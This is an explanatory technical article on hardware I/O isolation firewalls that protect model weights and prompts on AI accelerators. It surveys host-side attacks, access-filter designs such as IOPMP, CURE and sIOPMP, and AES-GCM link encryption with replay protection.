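# I/O isolation firewalls for trusted execution on FPGA, GPU and ASIC AI accelerators

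## What an accelerator exposes to its host, and what a firewall closes

An AI accelerator is a chip that runs neural networks much faster than a general-purpose processor (CPU). It may be a graphics processing unit (GPU); a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose logic the user configures after manufacture; or an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), designed only for this work. In a data centre, the accelerator usually sits in a server called the host. The host's operating system sends it work, and the host's hypervisor, the software that divides a server among virtual machines, assigns devices to customers. The host can normally read and write the accelerator's registers and memory. An I/O isolation firewall blocks that access by default and lets the remaining traffic through only at interfaces that check it and usually encrypt it.

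Accelerators need I/O isolation when the owner of the data does not control the machine. A company that rents a cloud GPU risks exposing its model weights and its users' prompts to everyone who administers the server and anyone who has broken into it. The risk is greater for a developer who sells a device with a model inside, because the buyer holds the hardware and can attach instruments to it.

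### One request on an unprotected machine

On a server with no firewall, everything that passes between the server and the accelerator crosses PCIe, the standard link for plug-in devices, in packets. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) explains that a write from the CPU takes one packet, which carries the data, while a read takes a request packet and a completion packet matched by a shared tag. Software triggers these packets through memory-mapped I/O (MMIO), which makes a device's registers and memory appear as ordinary addresses. A base address register (BAR) on the device defines each window of addresses. When a program accesses one of these addresses, the CPU hands the access to the PCIe root complex, the top of the tree of devices, which sends a packet to the right device. An attacker who controls the operating system can change that routing, which is one of the weaknesses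 that *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) aims to fix.

AWS documents a 64 MiB window for registers and a 128 GiB window for traffic to the card's memory on its F2 servers, which carry FPGAs for rent. On NVIDIA GPUs, the first window, BAR0, gives access to control registers. envytools' *PCI BARs and other means of accessing the GPU* lists the master interrupt control and switches that turn off whole engines among these registers. A hostile operating system can use these windows exactly as the legitimate driver does.

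The driver first lays out memory. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) describes how the driver for an NVIDIA GPU uses the BARs to write page tables into the GPU's memory. These tables translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations, so an attacker who controls the driver can map a customer's memory into the attacker's own command queue. The attacker can also ignore the page tables and read device memory directly over MMIO. At this stage, the weights and the prompt are in host memory. *SoK* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 51 designs for protecting accelerators, starts its list of attacks here. The operating system or the hypervisor can copy the data, swap the input, inject code into the task, or change a buffer pointer so that the accelerator computes on the wrong data. Someone with physical access can extract the same data from the memory chips.

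Software starts work on a GPU by placing commands in a buffer in host memory and writing a pointer to them into a GPU register over MMIO. The GPU's command processor then fetches the commands and passes them to the engines that copy and compute. An attacker who edits the buffer can choose which kernel (a program that executes on the GPU) runs and with what parameters. Wang and colleagues also describe less obvious attacks. An attacker can reorder, drop or repeat tasks, or end one early through a control register. An attacker can also give protected software a false value, such as the wrong address for a page table, so that it guards the wrong region. Security researchers call this use of false values an Iago attack.

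Bulk data moves by direct memory access (DMA). A copy engine on the accelerator reads the weights and the prompt from host memory without the CPU copying them. An input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) translates and checks the addresses that devices use for DMA. On an ordinary server the IOMMU does not do the firewall's job, because the hypervisor programs it. It protects the host from a misbehaving device but does not protect the customer's data from the host. A hostile hypervisor can give a second device access to the buffer that holds the weights, and Wang and colleagues count DMA-capable peripherals among the attacker's tools.

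A probe on the link can capture the same transfer. Zhu and colleagues put a commercial PCIe analyser between host and GPU and recorded the traffic while a model processed a single image. From such recordings they completely rebuilt three image-recognition networks, on three consumer NVIDIA cards, in 5 to 17 minutes, and the copies had exactly the same accuracy as the originals on 10,000 test images. The networks were small by today's standards, but the weights of a model of any size cross the link in plaintext if nothing encrypts them. Even with encryption, a probe may still learn something about the model. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) describes model extraction by a passive listener who sees only the addresses on the PCIe and memory buses and none of the data.

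Inside the chip, the packets become reads and writes. FPGAs and many other chips use the AXI standard for these. Arm's *AMBA AXI Protocol Specification* (2004) defines five independent channels between the block that sends requests and the block that responds: read address, read data, write address, write data and write response. (Arm now calls these blocks the manager and subordinate, a change that its *AMBA AXI Protocol Specification* (2023) dates to 2021.) The address channels carry the address and control information, the data travels separately in a burst, and a response signals that a write is complete. A firewall can therefore check a request's address and control signals without examining the data. However, a burst gives only its starting address, so the firewall has to calculate how far the burst will reach.

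The F2 servers show how many interfaces an accelerator can expose to its host. The provider's fixed logic on the FPGA, called the shell, controls the PCIe connection and converts its traffic to AXI for the customer's design. According to AWS, the register window becomes a narrow AXI-Lite interface and the memory window a 512-bit AXI one. Another register interface carries requests from the function that the provider's management tools use, and an outbound port lets the design read and write the server's memory. On the wide inbound interface, an identifier shows whether a request came over PCIe directly or from a DMA channel. However, the shell does not support AXI's protection signals, so requests carry no label that distinguishes trusted senders from untrusted ones. A firewall in the customer's design has to cover all of these interfaces, and whoever controls the shell can read anything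 that passes through it in plaintext.

While the model runs, its weights and the user's prompt are in the accelerator's memory. The operating system and hypervisor can try to reach them through MMIO or rewrite the register that holds the page tables' address. If several customers share the device, another task may also be hostile. Wang and colleagues describe one that watches the victim's execution or reads its memory through altered page tables. The answer returns by DMA to host memory, where the host can read it or replace it with an older result. The host can also route the whole task to an emulated device and observe everything the task does, without any access to the real accelerator.

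Designers differ over how many of these threats they try to counter. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes a strong adversary for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. It controls the host's boot firmware, operating system, hypervisor and peripherals, and it can watch and alter traffic on the link, load different firmware onto the GPU, or move the card from one customer to another. The threat model excludes denial of service, since an operator can always refuse service, and attackers who open the chip package to probe its internal wiring. Volos and colleagues also exclude side channels, meaning leaks through timing or access patterns. Jang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on PCIe because their design uses an unmodified GPU.

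### Why the processor's own protection stops short

CPUs already protect against a hostile host with trusted execution environments (TEEs), which shield code and data from the rest of the machine and from its operator. Older TEEs, such as Intel SGX, protect a portion of one program. Newer ones, including Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA, protect an entire virtual machine, called a confidential VM. Gu and colleagues explain that each confidential VM has its own temporary key, which an encryption engine in the CPU's memory controller uses to encrypt and decrypt everything that moves between the CPU and the VM's private memory.

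Every such scheme depends on a trusted computing base (TCB), the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Wang and Oswald (2024) note in their survey, *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, that a flaw in any part of the TCB puts the whole system at risk. Designers therefore try to keep it small, although Wang and Oswald caution against ranking designs by TCB size alone.

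The CPU's protection covers only the CPU and the private memory. Devices are untrusted, so they may not use DMA on private memory. Data for a device goes into a staging buffer in shared memory, which the VM's key does not protect. This works well for disks and network cards, because the VM can encrypt the data first and the device only has to store or forward ciphertext. But an accelerator has to compute on the data it receives, and Gu and colleagues stress that code and data must end up in plaintext in the GPU's memory.

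With an ordinary accelerator, the confidential VM therefore has two bad choices. If it puts plaintext in the staging buffer, the host can read it. If it puts ciphertext there, the accelerator needs a key and somewhere to decrypt that the host cannot access. Moving the application into a TEE on the CPU solves neither problem. Volos and colleagues observe that when a program multiplies matrices on a GPU, a privileged attacker can easily recover the matrices and the result even if the program runs inside a CPU enclave. Zhu and colleagues likewise assume that the host and GPU are each well protected, and attack the link between them.

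The argument applies to accelerators that have their own memory. On many phone and embedded chips, the GPU shares main memory with the CPU, so the CPU's access controls can also cover the data while the GPU works on it.

An accelerator's protection can also depend on the CPU TEE. In NVIDIA's system, the confidential VM holds the data before it goes to the GPU and has full rights to configure the GPU, so it belongs to the TCB. Gu and colleagues conclude that compromising the VM also undermines the GPU's protection. However, nine of the 51 designs that Wang and colleagues examine do without a CPU TEE, and they argue that driver software can often manage a task, for instance by allocating its memory, without seeing the data.

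### What counts as a firewall

The definition of a firewall used here comes from an appendix to *BOLT* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which presents an FPGA database that hides which records its users look up. *BOLT* assumes that accelerators are already protected, and the appendix summarises how earlier designs protect them. A firewall restricts direct access from outside, and all device I/O, whether MMIO, DMA or AXI, must go through secure interfaces. Confidential code and data are in plaintext only inside the firewall, and anything that leaves is encrypted. The appendix refers to a hardware firewall but adds that some designs use software, so the term covers both.

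A firewall in this sense does three jobs, and it is easiest to see why by leaving one out.

Encrypting the link achieves little without a filter to decide which accesses may pass, because the accelerator decrypts the weights into its own memory, where the host can read them through a BAR window. Encryption is still necessary, since even a perfect filter leaves the weights unprotected on the PCIe link and in the staging buffer, where a probe or a hostile hypervisor can collect them. The encryption must also make changes detectable, or an attacker could alter traffic without being able to read it.

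The remaining job is attestation, in which the device uses a signed report to prove its identity and which firmware it runs. A user who skips this step may set up strong encryption with the emulated device from the attack list, or with a real accelerator whose firmware someone has replaced.

A firewall cannot block every request from the host, because the driver still has to allocate memory and submit work. In Graviton, for example, a design by Volos and colleagues, the driver has no direct access to the page tables and must send its allocation requests to the GPU's command processor. The command processor tracks who owns each piece of memory and refuses requests that would give one customer's memory to another. The host can therefore still manage the GPU's resources without being able to read customers' data.

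Protection also depends on where the trusted boundary lies. Volos and colleagues trust a GPU's memory because recent server GPUs have it in the same package as the processor, connected through silicon that is extremely hard to tap. Ordinary memory modules lack this protection. The F2 card, for example, has a DDR4 module in addition to the memory in the FPGA's package, and an attacker could probe the copper traces that lead to the module. On a card like that, the boundary has to run around the chip package, and the design has to encrypt whatever it stores in the module.

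### Where it can sit

Designers have put firewalls in the accelerator, on the bus between accelerator and host, and in software on the host. Wang and colleagues counted the designs in their survey by where they place access control, and many fall into more than one category.

| Place of the access control | Separate accelerators (34 designs) | Accelerators integrated with the CPU (17 designs) |
|---|---|---|
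| In the accelerator | 26 | 6 |
| On the bus | 6 | 3 |
| In hypervisor-level software | 4 | 2 |
| In the host's firmware | 1 | 11 |

The table counts published designs, not machines in use, but the split has a practical reason. Cloud servers mostly run on Intel and AMD processors whose firmware outsiders cannot change, so the natural place for a separate accelerator's firewall is on the accelerator itself. Makers of embedded systems can often modify the firmware, and their CPUs already include hardware that blocks access to regions of memory.

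A firewall inside the accelerator covers the most attacks. It can stop attacks from the host's operating system and hypervisor, attacks from hostile tasks on the same device, and some physical tampering with the device's memory. However, the manufacturer has to build it in unless the accelerator is an FPGA that the user can program. A filter on the bus can protect a device that nobody can modify. It blocks forbidden reads and register writes before they reach the accelerator, and it can stop leaks on the link if it also encrypts the traffic. The design by Jang and colleagues works partly as a bus filter. It freezes the routing in the PCIe root complex once a protected copy of the GPU driver has started, so that a hostile operating system can no longer redirect the traffic.

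A firewall in host software needs no new hardware, but its protection depends on its privilege level. A check in the hypervisor layer can block the operating system, and firmware beneath that layer can also block the hypervisor. Honeycomb, which Guo and colleagues cite as an example of a software firewall, uses two security monitors to intercept all traffic between applications and an AMD GPU. Software filtering does not protect against a probe on the link, so these designs also need to encrypt traffic there.

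Wang and colleagues found four designs that split control between the CPU and the accelerator. Three of them, from Arm, AMD and Intel, follow TDISP, an industry standard for assigning a verified device to a confidential VM.

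## How a hardware filter decides which accesses pass

A hardware filter sits between the senders of requests, such as the host's CPU or a DMA engine, and their targets, such as an accelerator's registers or memory. Each request carries a source identity, a starting address, a length and a read/write flag. The filter compares these with a table of rules and forwards or refuses the request.

A filter on accesses coming into an accelerator protects the weights from the host, while a filter on the accelerator's outgoing DMA protects main memory from the accelerator, and some systems need both. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs filter access to their registers, and PCIe filters outside the accelerator make similar checks on the link.

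### The lookup, step by step

RISC-V, an open family of processor standards, has a specification for such a filter called IOPMP (input/output physical memory protection). Feng, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *sIOPMP*, explain its tables. Each sender, or group of senders with the same permissions, has a source ID. One table links the source ID to groups of rules, and each rule gives an address range with its read and write permissions. Rules have a fixed priority, and the lowest number wins. A complete check, including the request's length, has five steps:

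1. Use the source ID to select the rules that apply to this sender.
2. Calculate the last byte the request will touch, which is the starting address plus the length minus one.
3. Find the lowest-numbered selected rule whose range includes any byte of the request.
4. Forward the request if that rule covers every byte and permits the read or write, and refuse it otherwise.
5. If no selected rule includes any of the bytes, refuse the request.

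Suppose an accelerator has 64 KB of addresses and its filter holds four rules:

| Rule | Sender | Bytes | Read | Write | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Host | 0–255 | No | No | Key registers |
| 1 | Host | 0–6,143 | Yes | Yes | Command area |
| 2 | Host | 6,144–8,191 | Yes | No | Status registers |
| 3 | Decryption engine | 8,192–65,535 | Yes | Yes | Weights and prompts |

The host sends three AXI bursts. The first writes 16 four-byte words starting at byte 1,024, so it ends at byte 1,087. Rule 1 covers that whole range and permits writes, so the filter forwards the burst.

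Next, the host tries to read 256 bytes of weights from byte 8,192. Rule 3 covers those addresses but applies only to the decryption engine. No rule gives the host access to them, so the filter blocks the read.

Finally, the host tries to write 16 words of 8 bytes each, starting at byte 6,080. The host may write at that address, but the burst ends at byte 6,080 + 128 − 1 = 6,207, and its second half would overwrite 64 bytes of status registers. A filter that checked only the starting address would allow the burst. The five-step check rejects the whole burst because rule 1, the first rule to match, covers only part of it.

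AXI forbids bursts that cross a 4 KB boundary, and PCIe has the same limit for memory requests. A legal burst can therefore straddle two regions only if the border between them lies inside a 4 KB page, such as at byte 6,144. Designers can prevent such bursts by aligning every region to 4 KB, as long as the system enforces the 4 KB limit on senders.

Because rule 0 takes priority over rule 1, the designer can protect the keys with one extra rule instead of splitting the command area around them. If the host reads byte 128, both rules cover the address, and rule 0 blocks the read. A read of bytes 128 to 383 also fails because it overlaps rule 0's range, even though rule 1 covers every byte.

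Under default denial, the filter refuses any access that no rule covers. If a designer forgets to list a register, the register doesn't work, and the developer finds out in testing. If the filter allowed access to unlisted addresses, the forgotten register could leak data for years without anyone noticing.

Some designs do not deny every sender by default. *CURE* (Bahmani, Brasser and colleagues, 2020) builds and tests a RISC-V security architecture in which a protected program can reach only the memory assigned to it, but the ordinary operating system can reach any memory that nobody has claimed. Data is therefore safe from the operating system only once trusted software has assigned the memory region that holds it.

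### What the sender gets back

Feng and colleagues built two ways to refuse a request. In the simpler one, an extra block on the bus returns an error immediately and the burst stops. In the other, called packet masking, the filter blanks the data in a forbidden write and puts zeros in the reply to a forbidden read. Masking takes longer because the filter has to check replies as well as requests, and the device still processes the whole burst. CURE redirects forbidden requests to an unused region of memory filled with zeros.

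Returning zeros for a refused read keeps the bus running but can hide a fault, because an accelerator that receives zeros in place of weights may finish its work and return a wrong answer. Both designs therefore also send an interrupt to trusted software, and Feng and colleagues' design records the address and sender of the refused request.

### Identifying the sender

The lookup is only as reliable as the source identity. *System-Level Isolation for Mixed-Criticality RISC-V SoCs* (Cunha, Martins and colleagues, 2026) compares the filters in commercial chips and finds that the checking logic is fairly simple, but the way chips identify senders varies widely. Many manufacturers wire a fixed number to each sender, such as the 15-bit number in AMD's Zynq UltraScale+ chips. In NXP's S32G processors, the Cortex-A53 cores in a cluster share one identifier, so no filter further along can distinguish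 between them. Renesas's Synergy chips give permissions to groups of senders, so the least trusted member of a group receives every permission that any other member needs. IOPMP leaves the assignment of identities to the chip's designer.

CURE identifies the running software as well as the hardware. Each CPU core has a register that holds the ID of the protected program it is executing, and the core sends this ID with every request. AXI's optional user-defined signals can carry the ID. DMA devices need no ID in CURE because each one has its own filter at the port where it connects to the bus.

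These methods work inside one chip. When the accelerator is on a PCIe card, requests from the CPU reach it through the root complex and usually carry no label identifying the software that caused them. The card's filter cannot distinguish a confidential VM's write from the hypervisor's, so it has to treat both as hostile, and the accelerator has to identify the VM's messages cryptographically.

### Writing and locking the rules

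A filter can't protect against a host that can edit its table. Trusted software can also be a weak point when too much of it can edit the table. Cunha and colleagues give the example of Arm's TrustZone Address Space Controller (TZASC), which filters accesses to main memory. The operating system on the trusted side of the chip can reprogram the TZASC at any time, so an attacker who compromises that operating system can override permissions for the entire chip.

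In CURE, a small program called the security monitor configures the filter. It has about 3,100 lines of code, more than four-fifths of them cryptography. The filter's own registers have addresses on the bus, and at boot the monitor assigns those addresses to its own ID. The filter then blocks all other software from changing its settings, including the rest of the firmware, which runs at the same privilege level. Only the hardware can write the monitor's ID into a core's register, and it does so when the core switches to the monitor. Software firewalls often rely on similar monitors to program the hardware's access controls.

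IOPMP has a sticky lock for rules that never need to change after boot. Once software sets the lock bit on a source's register, nobody can change that register until the chip resets. A cloud server that moves devices between customers cannot lock everything, so its safety still depends on the monitor. As a compromise, Feng and colleagues let the operating system's kernel manage some low-priority rules for its own devices, while the monitor's higher-priority rules override them.

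With AMD's confidential VMs, the hypervisor still programs the IOMMU. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, explains that the IOMMU also checks DMA against a table that records who owns each page of memory. The IOMMU blocks DMA to a VM's private pages, whatever the hypervisor has programmed, and permits DMA to shared pages and the hypervisor's own pages. Devices that the VM has verified can receive an exemption.

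### Changing rules while requests are moving

A rule change takes several steps, and requests can arrive between them. If software moves a device from one pair of memory regions to another, one rule may briefly be new while the other is still old. Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker could use this moment to reach both the old and the new memory. Their filter blocks the device's DMA until the whole change is complete, while other devices continue. Because the filter works in stages, a request may already be inside it when the block begins, so an additional circuit tracks these requests to keep the bus and the filter in agreement. Blocking takes 35 CPU cycles, and each rule takes 14 more. A change to 64 rules took 909 cycles.

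The firewall in *Protection of heterogeneous architectures on FPGAs* (Cotret, Gogniat and Sepúlveda Flórez, 2016) makes new requests wait on the AXI bus while its rules are being updated. A transfer on an AXI channel happens only when the sender signals "valid" and the receiver signals "ready", so the firewall holds its ready signals low during the update. It then checks the waiting request against the new rules. This way, it needs no memory to store requests. A separate processor with its own bus and on-chip code writes the new rules, and it can also quarantine a block of the chip, which stops all reads and writes.

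IOMMUs cache recent address translations, so after software withdraws a device's permission, the device can keep using the old translation until software clears it from the cache. Linux can clear each translation immediately or wait and clear many together. Feng and colleagues found that immediate clearing reduced network throughput by 20% to 38% on an Intel server. Delayed clearing was faster but left a period in which a hostile device could still reach the memory.

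Old data can also remain inside the device itself. CURE's monitor clears a peripheral's internal memory before assigning it to a new owner.

### Three filters and what they cost

The designs by Cotret et al., Bahmani et al. and Feng et al. place similar checks at different points on a chip. The table shows their use of lookup tables (LUTs), the basic logic blocks of an FPGA. The researchers used different FPGAs and baselines, so the figures indicate scale but cannot be used to rank the designs.

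| Design | Rules | Added logic | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA bus firewalls | Up to 10 per firewall in the area tests | 293 LUTs per firewall; 2,689 with encryption | 6 cycles; 28 with encryption |
| CURE | 15 memory regions, plus registers for each device | 5,276 LUTs at main memory; 248 per peripheral; 112 per DMA device | None |
| sIOPMP | More than 1,000 | 1.21% more LUTs for 512 rules | About 1 cycle per read with a two-stage checker |

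Cotret and colleagues put a firewall on each block of an image-processing system with two small processors. The firewall looks up the address of each access in a table of ranges, reads the matching policy from on-chip memory, and checks the access's direction and word size against it. An address outside every range raises an error flag. The check takes four cycles for each 32-bit word, and the interface that holds the data takes two more.

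The firewall in front of external memory also encrypts data with AES-GCM, a cipher mode that reveals any change to the data. Encryption takes up about 90% of that firewall's logic. The whole system grew from 8,354 to 12,215 LUTs, and applications ran 4% to 18% slower, with the smallest slowdown in a program that used no hardware encryption. The figure of 293 LUTs for a plain firewall is uncertain because the parts listed beside it add up to only 123.

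The same researchers estimated that sending every check to one central manager would raise the smallest slowdown from 4.18% to 6.18%, because each request would need a round trip to the manager. A central manager would also be a single point of failure.

CURE's filter adds no delay because it works while the bus is choosing which request to serve next. Each rule holds a base address and a mask that marks which address bits must match, so hardware can check it quickly. The main-memory filter added 8.6% to the logic of a two-core chip. CURE as a whole slowed standard benchmarks by 15.33% on average, but it does much more than filter accesses. For example, it flushes caches when a core switches between programs.

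CURE can also give a protected program exclusive use of an accelerator. The monitor assigns the accelerator's registers to that program alone and restricts the accelerator's DMA to memory that the two share. Bahmani and colleagues argue that traffic between the program and the accelerator then needs no encryption, since no other software can reach it. That holds under their threat model, which excludes physical attacks, but a probe on a PCIe link could still read the unencrypted data.

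The prototype of CURE supports 13 protected programs at a time, each with one contiguous memory region. Feng and colleagues wanted a filter for servers, where a DMA controller may work with as many as 1,024 separate buffers. But a simple IOPMP checker compares rules one after another within a single clock cycle, so a longer rule table needs a slower clock. On their FPGA prototype, the simple checker ran at the full 60 MHz with 128 rules but could not meet the timing requirements at all with 1,024.

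sIOPMP compares rules in pairs and passes the higher-priority match up a tree, so searching 1,024 rules takes ten levels of comparison. It also splits the work into stages so that a new request can enter before the last one has finished. With three stages, the filter held the full clock speed beyond 1,024 rules. In a worst-case test of the two-stage version, 64 consecutive reads took 1,575 cycles instead of 1,510. When two devices were reading at once, throughput fell only from 5.18 to 5.08 bytes per cycle, because the requests overlapped.

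The number of devices is a separate limit. sIOPMP keeps the rules for about 60 busy devices in hardware and loads rules for other devices from protected memory when needed. Loading eight rules takes 341 cycles. This works well only if the system correctly identifies the busy devices. In one test, a busy device that was treated as an occasional one lost 85% of its throughput when another device sent one request for every ten from the busy device.

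sIOPMP protects the memory of TEEs on the host from devices, and its threat model treats GPUs and other accelerators outside the chip as possibly compromised. It does not stop the host from reading an accelerator's own memory, so it does only half of what an accelerator's firewall must do.

Lattice Semiconductor sells a ready-made filter, the *RISC-V AHB-L I/O Physical Memory Protection (IOPMP) IP Core*, that prevents DMA controllers from reaching regions reserved for the CPU. Cunha and colleagues built an alternative that checks which "world", or isolated group of software and hardware, a request belongs to. Its delay stays the same however the rules are configured, which matters in cars and industrial machines that must respond within a fixed time.

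### An IOMMU in front of an AI accelerator

An IOMMU can do the same job with page tables instead of a short list of regions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *End-to-End Implementation of IOMMU-Based DMA Isolation* with NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source neural network accelerator. They put NVDLA and a RISC-V processor on an FPGA and routed all of the accelerator's DMA through an IOMMU.

The slowdown depended heavily on the model. LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, took 41.7% longer to process with the IOMMU switched on (4.32 seconds instead of 3.05). A version of ResNet50, a much deeper image-recognition network, took only 1.05% longer (81.2 seconds instead of 80.3). Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to LeNet's frequent short transfers, which require repeated buffer setup and teardown. ResNet50 spends most of its time computing, which hides the delay.

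The IOMMU's cache held four translations, enough for 16 KB of memory with 4 KB pages. For any other page, the IOMMU had to read the page tables in main memory before forwarding the request. A larger cache would probably reduce the overhead for small models, but Liu and colleagues tested only one size.

Tests also made the accelerator attempt invalid accesses, using unmapped addresses, writes without permission, the wrong device settings and translations that software had withdrawn. The IOMMU blocked and reported them. To the user, a blocked access looked like a timeout because the accelerator kept waiting for data. Linux programs the IOMMU in this system, so a TEE would need either trusted software to control the page tables or an additional ownership check like AMD's.

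### How coarse regions limit an accelerator

The hardware also determines how precisely a designer can write the rules. Wang and colleagues compare four common mechanisms in their survey of accelerator designs. TZASC divides memory into regions. Arm's Granule Protection Check (GPC) labels each page as belonging to one of four "worlds", such as the normal world or the one for confidential VMs. RISC-V's Physical Memory Protection (PMP) is the CPU-side counterpart of IOPMP. Address translation is the page-table method that IOMMUs and CPUs use.

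| | Arm TZASC | Arm GPC | RISC-V PMP | Address translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest region | 32 KB | 4 KB | 4 bytes | 4 KB |
| Number of regions | Limited | Not limited | Limited | Not limited |
| Separate read and write permissions | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Control over running code from a region | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The input for LeNet in the NVDLA tests was 626 bytes. Under TZASC, it would need either its own 32 KB region, about 50 times its size, or a region shared with other data. If that data belonged to a different customer, the filter could not isolate one customer's data from the other's.

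The number of regions can be an even tighter limit. Feng and colleagues put TrustZone's maximum at 16. If each task on an accelerator needs separate regions for its weights, input, output and commands, four tasks would use up the entire table, even if each buffer were contiguous. Operating systems often scatter large buffers across memory, and every piece would need its own region. PMP can define very small regions but also supports too few of them, and in *COFFER*, Ren, Chen and colleagues identify this shortage as the reason that TEEs on RISC-V have been hard to scale.

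GPC can label any number of pages, but it does not distinguish reads from writes. GPC alone therefore cannot let several tasks read a shared copy of a model's weights while preventing all of them from changing it. It also cannot stop an accelerator from running code from a buffer that should contain only data.

Wang and colleagues conclude that relying too heavily on these firmware-controlled mechanisms can severely disrupt an accelerator's normal work. Many designs therefore combine a coarse filter that keeps the untrusted host out of a large protected area with page tables, controlled by trusted software, that separate the buffers and tasks inside it.

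## How permitted traffic is encrypted and checked

The filter on a PCIe card cannot identify who sent a request, so the receiver needs another way to verify the origin of permitted traffic. At the start of a session, the confidential VM and the accelerator agree on secret keys without revealing them to the host. The sender encrypts its data with one of these keys and adds a tag, a short code that only someone with the key can compute. The receiver checks the tag to confirm that the data came from a key holder and was not changed.

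### A transfer in and a transfer out

Suppose a confidential VM loads 80 GB of model weights into an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The weights pass through a staging buffer, which the host can also read. Gu and colleagues and *PipeLLM* (2024), which proposes a way to speed up these transfers, describe the main steps:

1. NVIDIA's CUDA library, running in the VM, splits the weights into chunks.
2. It encrypts a chunk with the key for host-to-device traffic and computes the tag.
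3. It writes the ciphertext and the tag to the staging buffer.
4. A copy engine on the GPU fetches both over PCIe by DMA.
5. The copy engine computes the tag again from the ciphertext it received. If the two tags differ, it rejects the chunk.
6. If they match, it decrypts the chunk and writes the plaintext into the compute protected region (CPR), the part of the GPU's memory that is closed to outside access.

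To return the answer, the copy engine reads it from the CPR, encrypts it with a separate key for device-to-host traffic, and writes the ciphertext and tag to the staging buffer. It can also send an encrypted completion signal. Software in the VM then checks the tag and decrypts the answer. It should copy the ciphertext into private memory first, as NVIDIA's driver does with replies to its commands, because the host could otherwise change the buffer between the check and the decryption.

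The best chunk size depends on the fixed overhead of each operation. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, traced transfers from a B200 GPU and found that each decryption call handled about 517 KB, the size of the staging buffer. Setting up the cipher took 3 to 6 microseconds even for small transfers. Transfers of 4 KB reached only 0.13 GB/s, while transfers of 64 MB reached 9.64 GB/s. Moving 80 GB of weights would take about ten minutes at the lower rate and about eight seconds at the higher.

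### How AES-GCM hides data and detects changes

These transfers use AES-GCM, which the US standards institute NIST specifies in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007). AES encrypts one 16-byte block at a time with a secret key. GCM uses AES to encrypt a series of counter values rather than the data itself. It then combines the result, called the keystream, with the data by XOR (⊕), which flips a data bit wherever the keystream has a 1.

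Each message also needs an initialisation value (IV), normally a 12-byte number, which does not have to be secret. If E is AES encryption under the shared key and ‖ joins two strings, the i-th block of plaintext P becomes ciphertext C as follows:

Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ E(IV ‖ i + 1)

The receiver XORs the ciphertext with the same keystream to recover the plaintext. Computing the tag T takes three more steps:

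H = E(0)

S = X₁·Hᵐ ⊕ X₂·Hᵐ⁻¹ ⊕ … ⊕ Xₘ·H

T = S ⊕ E(IV ‖ 1)

The blocks X₁ to Xₘ contain any data the sender wants to authenticate without encrypting, such as an address, then the ciphertext, then a final block that gives the lengths of both. The multiplication is in a finite field, so the result is always 16 bytes long. An attacker who changes the ciphertext would need a new S, but cannot compute it without the secret value H.

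This structure suits hardware because several AES units can work on different blocks at once, and a device that can predict the next IV can prepare the keystream before the data arrives.

A random 16-byte tag has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right. Dworkin notes that a cleverer forgery raises that chance in proportion to the number of blocks in the message. For a 4,096-byte chunk, which has 256 blocks of data and one for the lengths, such a forgery has about a 1 in 2¹²⁰ chance of success.

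The block counter has 32 bits, so the standard limits each message to 2³² − 2 blocks of 16 bytes, which is 32 bytes short of 64 GiB. A longer message would make the counter wrap around and repeat the keystream. The 80 GB of weights are 74.5 GiB, so they do not fit in one message. One huge message would also be impractical because the receiver must not use any of the plaintext until it has checked the tag at the end.

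### Why an initialisation value must never repeat

If a sender uses the same IV twice under one key, both messages have the same keystream. XORing the two ciphertexts cancels it:

C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′

An attacker who knows one plaintext can then read the other, up to the length of the shorter one. If one message was a buffer of zeros, its ciphertext is the keystream.

The damage to the tags is worse. Both tags include the same E(IV ‖ 1), so XORing them leaves S ⊕ S′. The attacker can see both ciphertexts, so H is the only unknown, and solving the equation will probably reveal it. The attacker can then make a valid tag for any ciphertext under that IV. Because flipping a bit of ciphertext flips the same bit of plaintext, an attacker who knows the original weights could replace them with others of the same length. Dworkin calls the rule against repeated IVs almost as important as keeping the key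 secret.

The usual way to follow the rule is to use a counter. The standard suggests using the first 4 bytes of the IV to identify the device or context and the other 8 as a message counter. The identifier matters on an H100 because several channels can share one copy engine's keys while each keeps its own IVs. Without the identifier, two channels that both started from zero would immediately repeat each other's IVs.

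IVs can also be random, but the standard then limits each key to 2³² messages to keep an accidental repeat very unlikely. Loading 80 GB in 4,096-byte chunks takes about 19.5 million messages, so one key would last for 219 loads with random IVs, or hundreds of billions with an 8-byte counter.

A counter can fail if the device loses power and the counter restarts from zero with the old key. The host controls the power, so an attacker could cause this. The standard requires a device that cannot recover its counter value to stop encrypting until it has a new key. NVIDIA's GPUs can delete all session keys and wipe their memory during a reset, before that memory becomes visible on the bus.

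### How counters stop replay on a stream

A valid tag proves that someone with the key created the message, but not that the message is new. The host could record an encrypted prompt and deliver it again later, and the tag would still be valid. Dworkin says that GCM does not prevent this by itself. The receiver can watch for repeated IVs, or the sender can include a message number or timestamp in the authenticated data.

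NVIDIA's system uses initialization vectors (IVs) to detect replayed, missing and reordered messages. According to *PipeLLM*, the VM and the GPU agree on a starting IV, and each adds one after every transfer. If the host records message 7 and replays it when the GPU expects message 12, the GPU checks the tag using IV 12, finds that it doesn't match and rejects the message. The IV does not have to be sent with the data, which saves 12 bytes per message, but the two sides must keep their IVs synchronized.

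### A single register write

The same method works for a register write, but the tag is much larger relative to the data. For example, to write a 4-byte value that starts a computation, the VM encrypts the value and computes a tag over both the ciphertext and the register's address, so that the host can't deliver a valid value to the wrong register. The host's driver passes the result through the BAR window, and the firewall checks the tag, decrypts the value and writes it to the register.

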